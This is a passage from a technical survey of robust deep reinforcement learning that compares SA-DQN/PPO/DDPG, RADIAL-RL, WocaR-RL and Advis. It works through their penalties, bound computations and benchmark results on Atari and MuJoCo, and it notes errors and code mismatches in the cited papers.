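The ordinary DQN's certified radius was practically 0 in every game. Fischer and colleagues take a radius above 1 to mean that no change of one brightness level can alter the action. But the reported radii are averages over states, and with an average of 1.08, many states could still have a radius below 1. They don't report the share of steps with a radius of at least 1, which would show how often the guarantee holds.

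*Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also trains a student, and its teacher is an ordinary, fragile policy. The students roughly matched their teachers' scores on Freeway, Bank Heist and Pong and stayed stable under PGD attacks with budgets up to 3/255, while the teachers' scores on Freeway and Road Runner fell to nearly 0 under attack. The evidence for the students' robustness is their scores under attack.

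Imitation needs a label, and a continuous action such as the force on a joint has no obvious label. Zhang and colleagues wanted a method that also handles continuous actions and trains the agent directly.

### Three penalties from one distance

For a DQN agent, the total variation distance D is either 0 or 1, and a step function gives gradient training nothing to follow. SA-DQN replaces it with a hinge, which is a loss that stops falling once a margin is large enough. For each state s in a training batch, with a* the action the network prefers at s, the penalty is

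max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }.

The inner difference is positive if another action has a higher Q-value than a* at some observation in the box. If it is negative, a* has the highest Q-value everywhere in the box. Once a* leads by at least the small margin c throughout the box, the penalty is constant and stops affecting the weights. In the braking example at ε = 0.1, the Q-value of driving on is 0.1 below that of braking at the worst observation, so the difference is −0.1 and a margin of c = 0.1 is met. Interval bounds would give a difference of +0.1, and the penalty would keep changing the weights of a network that is already safe.

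Since a* is only the action to which the network currently assigns the highest Q-value, it may be wrong, and the penalty can then make the error harder to correct. Early in training, the choice of a* is close to arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues train for 1.5 million frames without the penalty, raise ε over the next 4 million and hold it constant for the last 500,000.

In PPO, the network computes the mean μ(s) of the bell curve, and the covariance Σ is the same in every state. The total variation distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues go through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, using the inequality D ≤ √(KL/2). For two bell curves with the same covariance, most of the KL formula cancels and leaves

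KL = ½ · (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

If the joints are independent, the KL divergence is half the sum, over joints, of (shift ÷ standard deviation)². Suppose the car's braking force has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2, and a false reading moves the mean to 0.5. The KL divergence is then ½ · 0.5² = 0.125, so D is at most 0.25, and its exact value is 0.197. The same shift gives a smaller divergence when the policy's standard deviation is larger.

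The SA-PPO penalty takes the worst value of this expression in the box around each state and sums it over the states the agent visited. The theorem uses the largest distance over all states, but nobody can list all states, and a sum is easier to optimise. The drawback is that an attacked agent can end up in states it never visited in training, where the penalty had no effect.

A DDPG policy has no randomness, so D jumps to 1 as soon as the action moves at all. Zhang and colleagues get round this by imagining bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ on the action. If the false observation moves the action by a distance d, the two noisy distributions differ by

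D = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 ≈ 0.4 · d/σ for small d,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The SA-DDPG penalty is therefore proportional to the largest d in each box, summed over a batch. Their own theorem has 0.8 where this has 0.4, because its proof leaves out the factor of one half that keeps D between 0 and 1. The slip has no effect on training, since the factor disappears into the penalty's weight κ.

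### Searching the box and bounding it

All three penalties contain a maximum over the box, and for PPO ordinary gradient search cannot find it from the true state. The penalised quantity is never negative and is 0 at ŝ = s, so it has a smooth minimum there and its gradient is zero. For example, take a single reading with μ(ŝ) = 2ŝ, standard deviation 1 and true state 1. The quantity is 2(ŝ − 1)², and its slope is 4(ŝ − 1), which is 0 at 1. A search that starts at 1 never moves, but one that starts at 1.001, where the slope is 0.004, moves further out with every step. DDPG's unsquared distance has a sharp point at s, which gives no usable direction either. For SA-DQN, PGD works unchanged because the gap between two Q-values normally has a nonzero slope at the true state.

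Methods that use second derivatives would find a way out, at a higher cost. Zhang and colleagues use two cheaper ones. *Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD) adds random noise to each step of the search:

ŝ ← projection onto B(s) of [ŝ + η · gradient + √(2η/β) · ξ].

Here η is the step size, ξ is standard normal noise and β controls its size. The paper's appendix prints a minus sign before the gradient, which would lead the search back to s. The first noise term pushes ŝ off the flat spot, and the gradient then guides the search. PPO training uses ten steps per state and DDPG training uses five. Like any attack, SGLD gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, which may be much higher.

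The other way is convex relaxation, a family of methods that includes the linear relaxation of ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues use CROWN-IBP, a compromise between interval bounds and full CROWN, and mix in plain interval bounds on a schedule. They avoided using interval bounds alone because other researchers had found that this made training unstable. The relaxation gives an upper bound on the true maximum that is an ordinary function of the network's weights, so training can reduce it.

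In the braking example, suppose the worst observation in the box shifts the mean force by 0.12, so the true penalty is 0.18. SGLD might find a shift of only 0.10, which gives a penalty of 0.125. The relaxation might allow a shift of 0.15, which gives 0.28. Training with the SGLD penalty would then underestimate a real weakness, while training with the relaxation would penalise the network for a shift that no observation in the box causes.

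### One SA-PPO update

On Hopper, training consists of 976 rounds like this one:

1. The current policy controls the robot for 2,048 simulation steps with no attacker present, and the program records states, actions and rewards.
2. The program computes the discounted return that followed each state and fits the value network to these returns.
3. It estimates the advantage A of each recorded action, using the rewards and the value network.
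4. It sets the round's budget. The budget rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.075 over the first three quarters of training, reaches 0.075 in round 732 and stays there.
5. For every recorded state, SGLD searches the box for the largest shift of the mean, or the relaxation bounds it.
6. The program updates the policy network, in ten passes over the data and batches of 64, to minimise the average of −min(r·A, clip(r)·A) + κ·penalty.

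In the last step, r is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and clip(r) limits r to between 0.8 and 1.2. This part is standard PPO, and *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) writes it the same way. The printed SA-PPO algorithm omits the minus sign before the min. An action with an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5 contributes −min(3, 2.4) = −2.4, and raising its probability further does not reduce the loss any more. If making a good action more likely at s would open a large gap between the policy at s and at its neighbours, the penalty grows and offsets some of the gain. κ sets the penalty's weight. Zhang and colleagues chose κ from six values between 0.003 and 1 and otherwise kept settings that others had tuned for ordinary PPO.

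Training adds the penalty but never attacks the agent. Ordinary adversarial training, which does attack it, worked badly. PPO agents attacked on half of their training steps had clean returns of 174 on Hopper and −11 on Walker2d, compared with 3,168 and 4,620 for PPO agents trained without attacks. This may be because an agent that falls over as soon as it is attacked collects little experience of walking.

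### Atari: certification rates

The Atari experiments use ε = 1/255. Each cell gives the clean return and then the return under ten-step PGD.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 / −21 | 34.0 / 0 | 1,308 / 56 | 45,534 / 0 |
| DQN, half of training frames attacked | 10 / −21 | 25.4 / 0 | 1,126 / 9 | 22,944 / 14 |
| SA-DQN, trained with PGD | 21 / 21 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 34,032 / 20,402 |
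| SA-DQN, trained with relaxation | 21 / 21 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 44,638 / 44,732 |
| Action certification rate of the last agent | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.475 |

Every other agent in the table has a certification rate of 0, including the SA-DQN agents trained with PGD. PGD training corrects the network at the points the search finds but does nothing to keep the bounds narrow.

RoadRunner has the widest gap between certified and measured robustness. The relaxation certified fewer than half of the agent's steps, yet a 50-step PGD attack left the return at 44,678. Either the bounds are too loose to certify many safe steps or PGD misses action changes that exist, and the table doesn't show which. The certification rate also depends on training details. Li and colleagues later reported 81.9% for SA-DQN on the same game.

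Zhang and colleagues also compare their agents with the student method. However, the "imitation learning" scores in their table belong to Fischer and colleagues' adversarially trained student, which has no certificates, and were measured under a weaker four-step attack. Most of SA-DQN's advantage on BankHeist, 1,232 against 191 under attack, comes from a stronger starting agent, since the ordinary DQN agents score 1,308 and 222 in the two papers. Pong allows a fairer comparison, because both ordinary agents play it nearly perfectly. There the provable student scored 5.1, and SA-DQN scored 21 with every step certified.

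### MuJoCo: the heuristic against the bound

For PPO, each cell again gives the clean return and then the lowest return under any of five attacks.

| Robot (budget) | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO with SGLD | SA-PPO with relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,168 / 733 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid (0.075) | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

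Both versions beat ordinary PPO under attack on all three robots. On Humanoid the penalty also raises the clean return, and the gain holds in the median over at least 15 training runs. Zhang and colleagues had strengthened the Humanoid baseline by retuning PPO, which raised its return from about 2,000 with the published settings to about 5,000. SA-PPO did well even with the original settings, so the penalty may make training less sensitive to its settings.

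SGLD outperforms the relaxation on all three robots, although it gives no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues offer no explanation. A natural one is that the relaxation overestimates how far the action can shift. A network with loose bounds is then penalised for shifts that cannot happen, and training uses up some of its flexibility on tightening the bounds. If so, the gap should grow with the number of inputs, because interval bounds widen as inputs are added. The PPO results are consistent with this: the relaxation scores 13% below SGLD on Hopper, which has 11 inputs, 16% below on Walker2d, which has 17, and 23% below on Humanoid, which has 376.

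The DDPG results don't fit this pattern. Under the strongest attack, the relaxation agent's return is 25% below the SGLD agent's on Hopper (1,202 against 1,609) but only 9% below it on Ant, which has 111 inputs (1,820 against 2,007). On Walker2d the relaxation agent's return is higher (1,986 against 1,210). On InvertedPendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, it keeps the perfect return of 1,000, while the SGLD agent drops to 423. A single pair of agents is weak evidence, though, and the relaxation agent's returns over 50 runs on Walker2d have a standard deviation of 1,993, as large as their mean.

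The relaxation does better than PGD on three of the four Atari games and ties on Pong. One difference from continuous control is that a discrete action either changes completely or stays the same, so a single point that PGD misses can change the whole action, while an upper bound covers every point. If SGLD misses the worst point for a joint force, the force there is usually only somewhat further off than the one it found. This would favour bounds for discrete actions and a good search for continuous ones, though this wasn't tested directly in these experiments.

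The size of the penalty may also matter, because at the same κ the relaxation's larger value weighs more heavily against the reward term than the other version's does. The ranking could also change against stronger attacks.

### What a certificate covers when actions are continuous

For a robot, the certificate is only an upper limit on how far the action vector can move. Zhang and colleagues computed these limits for the DDPG agents, with each joint's action scaled from −1 to 1, and averaged them over 50 runs. On Hopper the limit was 0.050 for SA-DDPG and 2.612 for ordinary DDPG. On Walker2d it was 0.169 against 2.484, and on Ant 0.181 against 3.972. The ordinary agents' limits are close to useless, even though they were computed with CROWN, a tighter method than the plain intervals that were enough for the SA agents.

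A tight limit on the action did not ensure a high return under attack. Hopper has the tightest limit of the five tasks, yet its agent's return fell from 3,128 to 1,202. InvertedPendulum has the loosest, 0.787 compared with 0.992 for the ordinary agent, and its agent's return did not fall under any of the five attacks. Small errors in force can make a hopping robot fall over if they all push the wrong way at the wrong moment.

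The attacks on SA-PPO also support this. One attack looks for the observation that changes the action most, and the penalty is designed to reduce this change. Under this attack, the Hopper agent trained with relaxation earned a reward of 3,443. Another attack learns a Q-function for the policy and steers the agent towards low-value actions, and it reduced the same agent's reward to 1,236. The penalty treats action changes of equal size alike, even though they can lower the reward by very different amounts.

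For PPO, the certified quantity is the KL divergence, and its upper limit falls from 32.2 to 0.12 on Hopper, from 31.6 to 0.10 on Walker2d and from 925,140 to 3.5 on Humanoid. A KL divergence of 0.12 limits D to about 0.20, and one of 3.5 limits it to about 0.82. With γ = 0.99, the return-gap bound guarantees nothing unless D is below 0.01, so the Hopper certificate is about twenty times too weak to guarantee any return. A larger κ would tighten the certificates, but Zhang and colleagues note that it would also lower the agent's performance.

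### The reviewers' objections

The four NeurIPS reviewers liked Zhang and colleagues' paper, and the meta-review called it strong and well executed. The reviewers' objections are still useful for judging the method.

One reviewer suspected that the method needed a huge amount of computation. Training an Atari agent on a single graphics card from 2017 took about 15 hours with ordinary DQN, 40 with the PGD penalty and 50 with the relaxation. For the robots, most of the time goes into the physics simulation and the policy networks are small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, so ten extra search steps don't make training ten times as long. The same reviewer complained that the budgets were neither explained nor varied. The current version of the paper tests the PPO agents at several budgets, and SA-PPO's lowest return under attack is higher than PPO's at every one. The choice of 0.05 for one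 robot and 0.075 for another still looks arbitrary.

Another reviewer argued that the penalty was not new, calling it exactly the same as virtual adversarial training. Miyato and colleagues introduced that method in 2015 to penalise the change in a classifier's output within a small neighbourhood of each input. The published paper cites this work and responds that its own penalty rests on the theory of the SA-MDP. Both positions are defensible, since the formula is close to the older one but the link from action changes to lost return is new, though loose in practice. The reviewer wanted several smoothing methods compared on the same agents, which would have shown whether the particular penalty matters.

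The reviewer's hardest question concerned tasks in which the best policy has to change sharply. Suppose an obstacle stands almost exactly ahead of a car. The car should pass on the right if the obstacle is slightly to the left, and on the left if it is slightly to the right, so the best steering command jumps from one side to the other as the obstacle moves by a few centimetres. SA-PPO and SA-DDPG favour commands that change gradually, and a gradual change from right to left includes steering straight ahead. SA-DQN can still switch abruptly between two discrete actions, but for any state within ε of the switching point, some observation in the box triggers the other action, so the penalty cannot fall to its minimum of −c there. The reviewer expected substantial harm to ordinary performance in such cases, welcomed the reply's account of the limitations, and left an already high rating unchanged.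 None of the 2020 experiments was built around a switch of this kind, and the gain on Humanoid does not show how the methods would perform on one.

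## RADIAL-RL and WocaR-RL: training on bounds of the loss and of the return

The SA penalties charge an agent for any change of action that a perturbation can cause, whether the change would wreck the car or make almost no difference. RADIAL-RL (short for "robust adversarial loss") makes the charge depend on what the change would cost. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, train the network on a mixture of two losses:

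L = κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(adversarial loss).

The ordinary loss is the standard DQN or PPO loss. The adversarial loss uses interval bounds on the network's outputs over the perturbation box. One version is an upper bound on the ordinary loss at any observation in the box, and the other penalises overlap between the output ranges of different actions. The weight κ was 0.8 for DQN and 0.5 for PPO.

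### Two losses for a DQN agent

Suppose the car can brake, swerve or drive on, and bound propagation has produced these ranges.

| Action | Q-value at the true observation | Guaranteed range within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 10 | 9 to 11 |
| Swerve | 9.6 | 8.8 to 10.4 |
| Drive on | 4 | 2 to 7 |

A perturbation may make the car swerve, because 10.4 is above 9. It cannot make the car drive on, because 7 is below 9.

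In one stored step, the car braked and the DQN target was 10.5. The ordinary loss is (10.5 − 10)² = 0.25. Somewhere in the box the Q-value of braking might be as low as 9, so the upper-bound loss uses (10.5 − 9)² = 2.25. For each other action, it adds the squared distance from the Q-value to the farther end of its range, which is 0.64 for swerving and 9 for driving on. The total is 11.89, and most of it comes from the wide range of driving on, an action that no perturbation can trigger. The term for braking is the square of the loss that CAR-DQN later computed with intervals.

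The overlap loss works better in the experiments. For a stored step with action a, it is

L = Σ over other actions b of gap(b) · overlap(b),

gap(b) = max{0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)},

overlap(b) = max{0, upper(b) − lower(a) + ½·gap(b)}.

For swerving, the gap is 0.4 and the overlap is 10.4 − 9 + 0.2 = 1.6, so the product is 0.64. For driving on, the gap is 6 and the overlap is 7 − 9 + 3 = 1, so the product is 6. Driving on again contributes most of the loss, but this time it should, because braking leads it by only 2 in the worst case and the loss requires a lead of 3, half the ordinary lead of 6. With the same ranges, the SA-DQN penalty takes only the largest difference, which is 10.4 − 9 = 1.4 for swerving. It therefore penalizes a mistake that loses 0.4 in value and ignores one that loses 6.

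Training treats the gap as a constant, so gradient descent cannot reduce the loss just by making all Q-values equal. The required lead also scales with the gap, whereas SA-DQN uses a fixed lead of 1. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that a fixed lead distorts the Q-values of actions that naturally differ by less than 1. On an episode of Freeway, SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values, and RADIAL-DQN had smaller errors.

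The choice of one half strongly affects results in some games. On RoadRunner, the clean return was 44,495 with a factor of 0.5, 20,385 with 0.25 and 4,870 with 0.75. On BankHeist, 0.25 worked but 0.75 did not. The loss is also zero if the stored action has the lowest Q-value, which can happen after a random exploratory move. A symmetric version of the loss fixes this, but it reduced the clean return on RoadRunner to 34,905.

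### The PPO loss

A robot's network has no separate output for each possible joint force, so RADIAL-PPO has no output ranges to compare for overlap and uses the upper-bound design instead. PPO's loss for one stored action is −min(r·A, clip(r)·A), as in the SA-PPO update. Lowering the action's probability raises this loss if the advantage A is positive and reduces it if A is negative. RADIAL-PPO therefore computes the upper bound using the lowest probability that the bounds allow for actions with positive advantage and the highest for actions with negative advantage.

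In the car example, suppose the network's raw scores for the three actions are 2, 1 and 0, and a perturbation can move each score by up to 0.5. With the Q-values above, we get these figures.

| Action | Advantage | Probability | Possible range | Used in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | +0.6 | 0.67 | 0.42 to 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Swerve | +0.2 | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Drive on | −5.4 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.21 | 0.21 |

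If the new and old policies are still the same, a stored braking step adds −0.6 to the ordinary loss and −0.4 to the adversarial loss, while a step of driving on adds 5.4 and about 13, respectively. The gradient therefore mainly lowers the highest probability of driving on.

For a bell-curve policy, the bounds apply to the mean. Suppose the mean braking force is 0.6 at the true observation and can lie between 0.5 and 0.7. The standard deviation is 0.2, and the car used a force of 0.65. If that turned out well, the loss uses a mean of 0.5, the farthest possible from 0.65, which multiplies the probability density of 0.65 by 0.78. If it turned out badly, the loss uses a mean of 0.65, which multiplies the density by 1.03. The SA-PPO penalty would be the same in both cases.

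*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* reports that the released RADIAL code uses a different loss from the published one. The code takes the smallest of six products, using the lowest, highest and ordinary ratio r, each with and without clipping. But if the bounds are valid, the two losses are equal, because the smallest product always comes from the lowest ratio for a good action and from the highest ratio for a bad one.

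Minimising this bound makes one update robust but not a whole run, because the advantages come from runs without an attacker. They do not account for a perturbed action leading to a state where the next perturbation does more harm.

### RADIAL's results

For Atari, Oikarinen and colleagues trained the ordinary DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had released for another 4.5 million steps, raising ε to 1/255 over the first 4 million. Each cell below gives SA-DQN first and RADIAL-DQN second. The attack is ten-step PGD.

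| Game | Clean return | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Steps certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,238 / 1,350 | 1,237 / 1,350 | 1,213 / 1,348 | 1,130 / 1,183 | 97.6% / 98.1% |
| Freeway | 30.0 / 33.2 | 30.0 / 33.4 | 30.1 / 33.4 | 27.7 / 29.1 | 100% / 99.8% |
| Pong | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | −19.8 / 21 | 100% / 89.4% |
| RoadRunner | 45,870 / 44,495 | 44,300 / 44,445 | 20,170 / 39,560 | 3,350 / 23,820 | 60.2% / 99.4% |

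RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN score about the same under attack at the training budget, except on BankHeist and Freeway, where RADIAL-DQN scores higher both with and without an attack. The differences are larger at budgets that neither method was trained on. On Pong, SA-DQN certifies more steps at 1/255 but collapses at 5/255, so a certification rate at one budget is weak evidence of robustness at a larger one.

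Plain intervals were enough for RADIAL-DQN, which took 17 hours to train, including the ordinary training, compared with 35 hours for SA-DQN on the same hardware. SA-DQN scored 0 on BankHeist when trained with plain intervals. The upper-bound loss did poorly on Atari. On RoadRunner, its agent's score fell from 40,815 to 4,240 under PGD at 1/255.

ProcGen is a set of games with program-generated levels, so agents can be tested on levels they have never seen. RADIAL-PPO trained on 200 levels of each game at a budget of 1/255. On new levels of Fruitbot, ordinary PPO scored 26.1 without an attack and 8.5 under PGD at 5/255, while RADIAL-PPO scored 26.1 and 25.8. On the training levels of Jumper, RADIAL-PPO had a lower clean return than PPO, 6.6 compared with 8.7.

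On the MuJoCo robots, under an attack that tries to change the action as much as possible, RADIAL-PPO had a return of 4,475 on Walker2d at ε = 0.075, compared with 3,264 for SA-PPO and 1,283 for ordinary PPO. On Hopper at the same ε, RADIAL-PPO had 3,252, SA-PPO 3,165 and ordinary PPO 1,524. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, RADIAL-PPO had 4,009 at ε = 0.15, slightly below SA-PPO's 4,173. But RADIAL-PPO trained for about 4 million steps, compared with about 2 million for the SA-PPO agents on Walker2d and Hopper. When Liang, Sun and colleagues later trained RADIAL-PPO for 2 million steps in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), its clean return on Walker2d was 2,143 instead of about 5,250.

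Oikarinen and colleagues avoid calling their method a "certified defence", the usual name for training on bounds, because training cannot certify anything about data the network has not seen, and each new observation needs its own certificate.

### The greedy worst-case reward

An attack gives only an upper bound on the worst return. To get a lower bound, one could compute the actions that some perturbation might trigger at each state, follow every possible sequence of these actions to the end of the run, and keep the lowest total reward. Oikarinen and colleagues call this total the absolute worst-case reward. It is a lower bound if both the game and the policy are deterministic, but with two possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ runs to follow.

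Their *greedy worst-case reward* (GWC) follows a single run. At each state it

1. computes the lower and upper bound of every action's Q-value,
2. lists every action whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound,
3. takes the listed action with the lowest Q-value at the true observation, and adds its reward to the total.

The computation therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the run. But GWC does not give a guaranteed lower bound on the return. Suppose the car reaches a fork where a perturbation could send it into either lane. The left lane has a Q-value of 10 because the car normally brakes at the next step, but a perturbation there can make it drive into a wall, for a return of −100. The right lane has a Q-value of 9, and the car earns 9 there whatever the attacker does. GWC takes the right lane because its Q-value is lower, and reports 9. An attacker could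 instead send the car left and then into the wall, which reduces the return to −100. GWC misses this attack because the Q-values at the fork assume no further perturbations.

GWC can also be too low, because loose bounds add actions to the list that no perturbation triggers. An ordinary agent trained with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic, a policy-based algorithm) kept a perfect score of 21 on Pong under PGD at 1/255, yet its GWC was −21. Either PGD missed a weakness or the bounds were too loose, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. On RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN's GWC was 45,770, higher than its clean return of 44,495, though the difference is within the noise.

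GWC amounts to a proof only when every list contains a single action. The run is then the same as the ordinary run, with a certificate at every step, and in a deterministic game the return under attack must equal the clean return.

Oikarinen and colleagues checked GWC against the exhaustive search on Freeway by testing whether the agent scored its first point within the first 80 steps. GWC matched the search at budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 (in units of 1/255). At 1.3 and 1.4 it matched in 37 of 40 episodes and was too optimistic in the other three. This is reassuring for Freeway, where the agent mostly has to keep walking forward, but a test of one point within 80 steps leaves little room for delayed traps like those in the fork.

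### WocaR-RL: Q-values under permanent attack

The fork goes wrong because GWC ranks the lanes by ordinary Q-values. WocaR-RL, for "worst-case-aware robust", learns Q-values that assume an attack at every later step. Liang and colleagues define a set A(s) of reachable actions, which contains every action the policy chooses at some observation in the box around s. Their *worst-attack Bellman operator* turns any guess Q into a new one:

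(TQ)(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ].

Here r is the reward for action a, and the average is over the next state s′. The operator is a contraction, by the same argument as for a fixed policy under its worst adversary. Applying it repeatedly therefore converges to a unique fixed point, the expected return after action a when the best possible attacker controls every later observation. At the fork, ignoring the discount, the left lane is worth −100 and the right lane 9, so the minimum now selects the left lane.

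Computing A(s) exactly is as hard as verifying the network exactly, so Liang and colleagues use bound propagation to compute a larger set that contains it. For discrete actions, this set is nearly the same as GWC's list. In the table of Q-values above, it consists of braking and swerving. If their worst-case values are 6 and 3, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, the learning target for the previous step is 1 + 0.99·3 = 3.97. For a robot, the set contains every action whose joint forces each lie within their bounds, including combinations that no single observation produces. The minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so the operator gives a lower bound on the worst return. If loose bounds let "drive on" into the set with a worst-case value of −50, the target drops to −48.5 even though the car would never drive on.

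The guarantee applies to the operator's exact answer, but the agent uses a neural network (the *worst-attack critic*) trained to approximate that answer, and its values can be too high. If they violate the equation by at most 0.1 at every state, the total error can be as large as 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99. Nothing bounds the violation in practice, because training only reduces its average over stored steps. Those steps come from runs without an attacker, so they rarely include states that only an attack leads to. For robots, a 50-step gradient search looks for the minimum over the set, and if it misses the minimum, the value is too high as well.

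On Walker2d and Ant, Liang and colleagues show that the learned value rises and falls during training along with the return under the strongest attack they tried. Training normalises the rewards, which puts the value and the return on different scales, so we cannot tell from the curves whether the value stays below the return.

The released code weakens the claim further. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* reports that the code computes the reachable set with ε = 0.01 for every robot, while the attacks use budgets from 0.05 to 0.15. The set therefore leaves out actions that the attacker can trigger, so even a perfectly trained critic would not bound the return at the stated budget.

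### How WocaR-RL trains the policy

WocaR-PPO adds κ times the worst-case value to the advantage in the PPO loss, with κ rising to 0.8 on three robots and 0.5 on Ant. Liang and colleagues motivate this with an agent that can walk home by a short route near a bomb or a longer, safer one. If the short route is worth 10 normally and −50 under attack, and the long route 8 and 7, then with κ = 0.8 the short route scores 10 − 40 = −30 and the long one 8 + 5.6 = 13.6. The action-stability penalty is the same for both routes if the agent's steps on each are equally steady. It makes the agent steadier beside the bomb, while WocaR-RL also encourages it to take the long route.

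WocaR-DQN uses three networks. One learns ordinary Q-values, another learns worst-case Q-values, and the third learns from a mixture of the two and selects the actions in the game.

WocaR-RL keeps the SA penalty but multiplies it at each state by a weight:

w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a).

If the best action is worth 2 more than the worst on an open road and 100 more near a wall, the same shift in the policy lowers the value 50 times as much near the wall. In Pong, the highest weights went to states with the ball close to the agent's paddle. RADIAL's gap plays a similar role for each pair of actions, but its bound covers only one step ahead. PPO has no ordinary Q-network, so its weight is the state's value minus the lowest worst-case Q-value. Liang and colleagues report that the weight improved robustness on all four robots, for SA-PPO as well as their own agent. The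 2026 paper reports not finding the weights in the released code.

### WocaR-RL's results and training cost

Each cell gives the clean return, then the lowest return under five attacks. Two of the attacks use attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues trained 100 attackers for each of the two and kept the worst result.

| Robot (budget) | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
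|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 / 160 | 3,705 / 856 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 / 804 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 / −2,580 | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,076 / 1,544 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

WocaR-PPO has the highest attacked return on every robot, and on HalfCheetah and Ant it also has the highest clean return of the three robust agents. Removing the SA penalty lowered its attacked return but left it ahead of the methods that train against a learned attacker. The appendix says WocaR-PPO uses the same LSTM, a network with memory, as the ordinary PPO agents, but it also says those agents have no LSTM. If only WocaR-PPO had memory, part of its lead could come from that. A 2026 re-test with far more attackers and without the SA penalty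 ranked WocaR-PPO last of six methods on all three robots tested.

On Atari, the largest differences appear at 3/255. On RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN scored 38,576 and WocaR-DQN 38,720 under PGD. Under a learned attacker, they scored 1,290 and 8,239, and SA-DQN scored 5,516. Liang and colleagues describe WocaR-DQN's advantage over RADIAL-DQN as a 539% gain, but the learned attacker had reduced all three agents' scores by at least four fifths from their levels without an attack.

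In Liang and colleagues' tests at 1/255, SA-DQN's score on Freeway fell from 30.0 to 20.1 under the learned attacker. Zhang and colleagues had certified their SA-DQN agent on 100% of its steps in that game at that budget, and no attack inside the box can lower the score of such an agent. The two papers list the same clean scores for SA-DQN on Freeway and RoadRunner, so the agents may be the same. Either the agents differ or some perturbations went outside the box. Certification rates for the agents Liang and colleagues tested would have shown which explanation is right.

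WocaR-RL takes relatively little time to train. All Atari agents trained for 6 million frames, which took about 18 hours for WocaR-DQN, 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 35 for SA-DQN. On Hopper, WocaR-PPO needed 2 million steps and 2.3 hours, while RADIAL-PPO needed 4 million steps and 3.2 hours, and SA-PPO needed 3.0 hours. WocaR-RL's gradient search for the worst action took 18% of its training time.

### Adversarial importance sampling

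WocaR-RL needs an extra network to estimate the return under attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* removes it. Its method, Advis, reuses the runs that PPO has already collected. Importance sampling estimates how well one policy would do from runs of another, by giving more weight to runs that the first policy would have made more likely. Advis takes RADIAL's worst-case probabilities, lowest for good actions and highest for bad ones, and gives each run the weight

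ρ = product over all steps of (worst-case probability ÷ probability under the policy that collected the run).

For example, two runs might have two steps each. The first has a return of 100 and two good actions with ratios of 0.8, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The second has a return of 40, a good action with a ratio of 0.8 and a bad one with a ratio of 1.3, so its weight is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. The average return without an attacker is 70. The weighted sum of the returns divided by the number of runs is (64 + 41.6)/2 = 52.8, and divided by the total weight it is 105.6/1.68 = 62.9. Because the ratios multiply along a run, the estimate covers the combined effect of several perturbed steps, whereas RADIAL-PPO treats each step separately.

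In Advis, the agent can maximise the estimate, minimise its squared difference from the clean return, or receive a penalty only when the estimate is below the clean return. None of these objectives was best on every robot.

The worst-case probabilities need not belong to an actual policy, so the paper's description of its estimators of the worst-case return as unbiased, or as converging to the right value with enough data, does not hold in general. In the three-action example the probabilities are 0.42, 0.11 and 0.21, which add up to 0.74. No single observation makes braking and swerving least likely and driving on most likely. The average ratio per step is 0.74, so the average weight over ten such steps is about 0.05. Dividing by the number of runs would give about a twentieth of the true return even if every run earned the same. Dividing by the total weight removes the error in that case,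 and the estimators that do this were generally the more robust choice in the paper's tests. The estimate also leaves out states that only an attacked agent would reach, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

Long products of ratios also tend to shrink to zero or grow very large. Advis raises ε slowly, computes the weights over short windows of a run and limits extreme values. With batches similar in size to the other methods', Advis took about 1.4 times as long to train as ordinary PPO, compared with 1.9 times for the SA penalty, 2.0 for RADIAL and 2.1 for WocaR-RL.

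In the paper's own tests, Advis had the highest worst return of the six methods on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Its lead on HalfCheetah (4,111 against 4,028 for RADIAL-PPO) was small compared with the standard deviation of several hundred. On Hopper, its worst return was 1,569, and its clean return of 2,600 was the lowest of the six.

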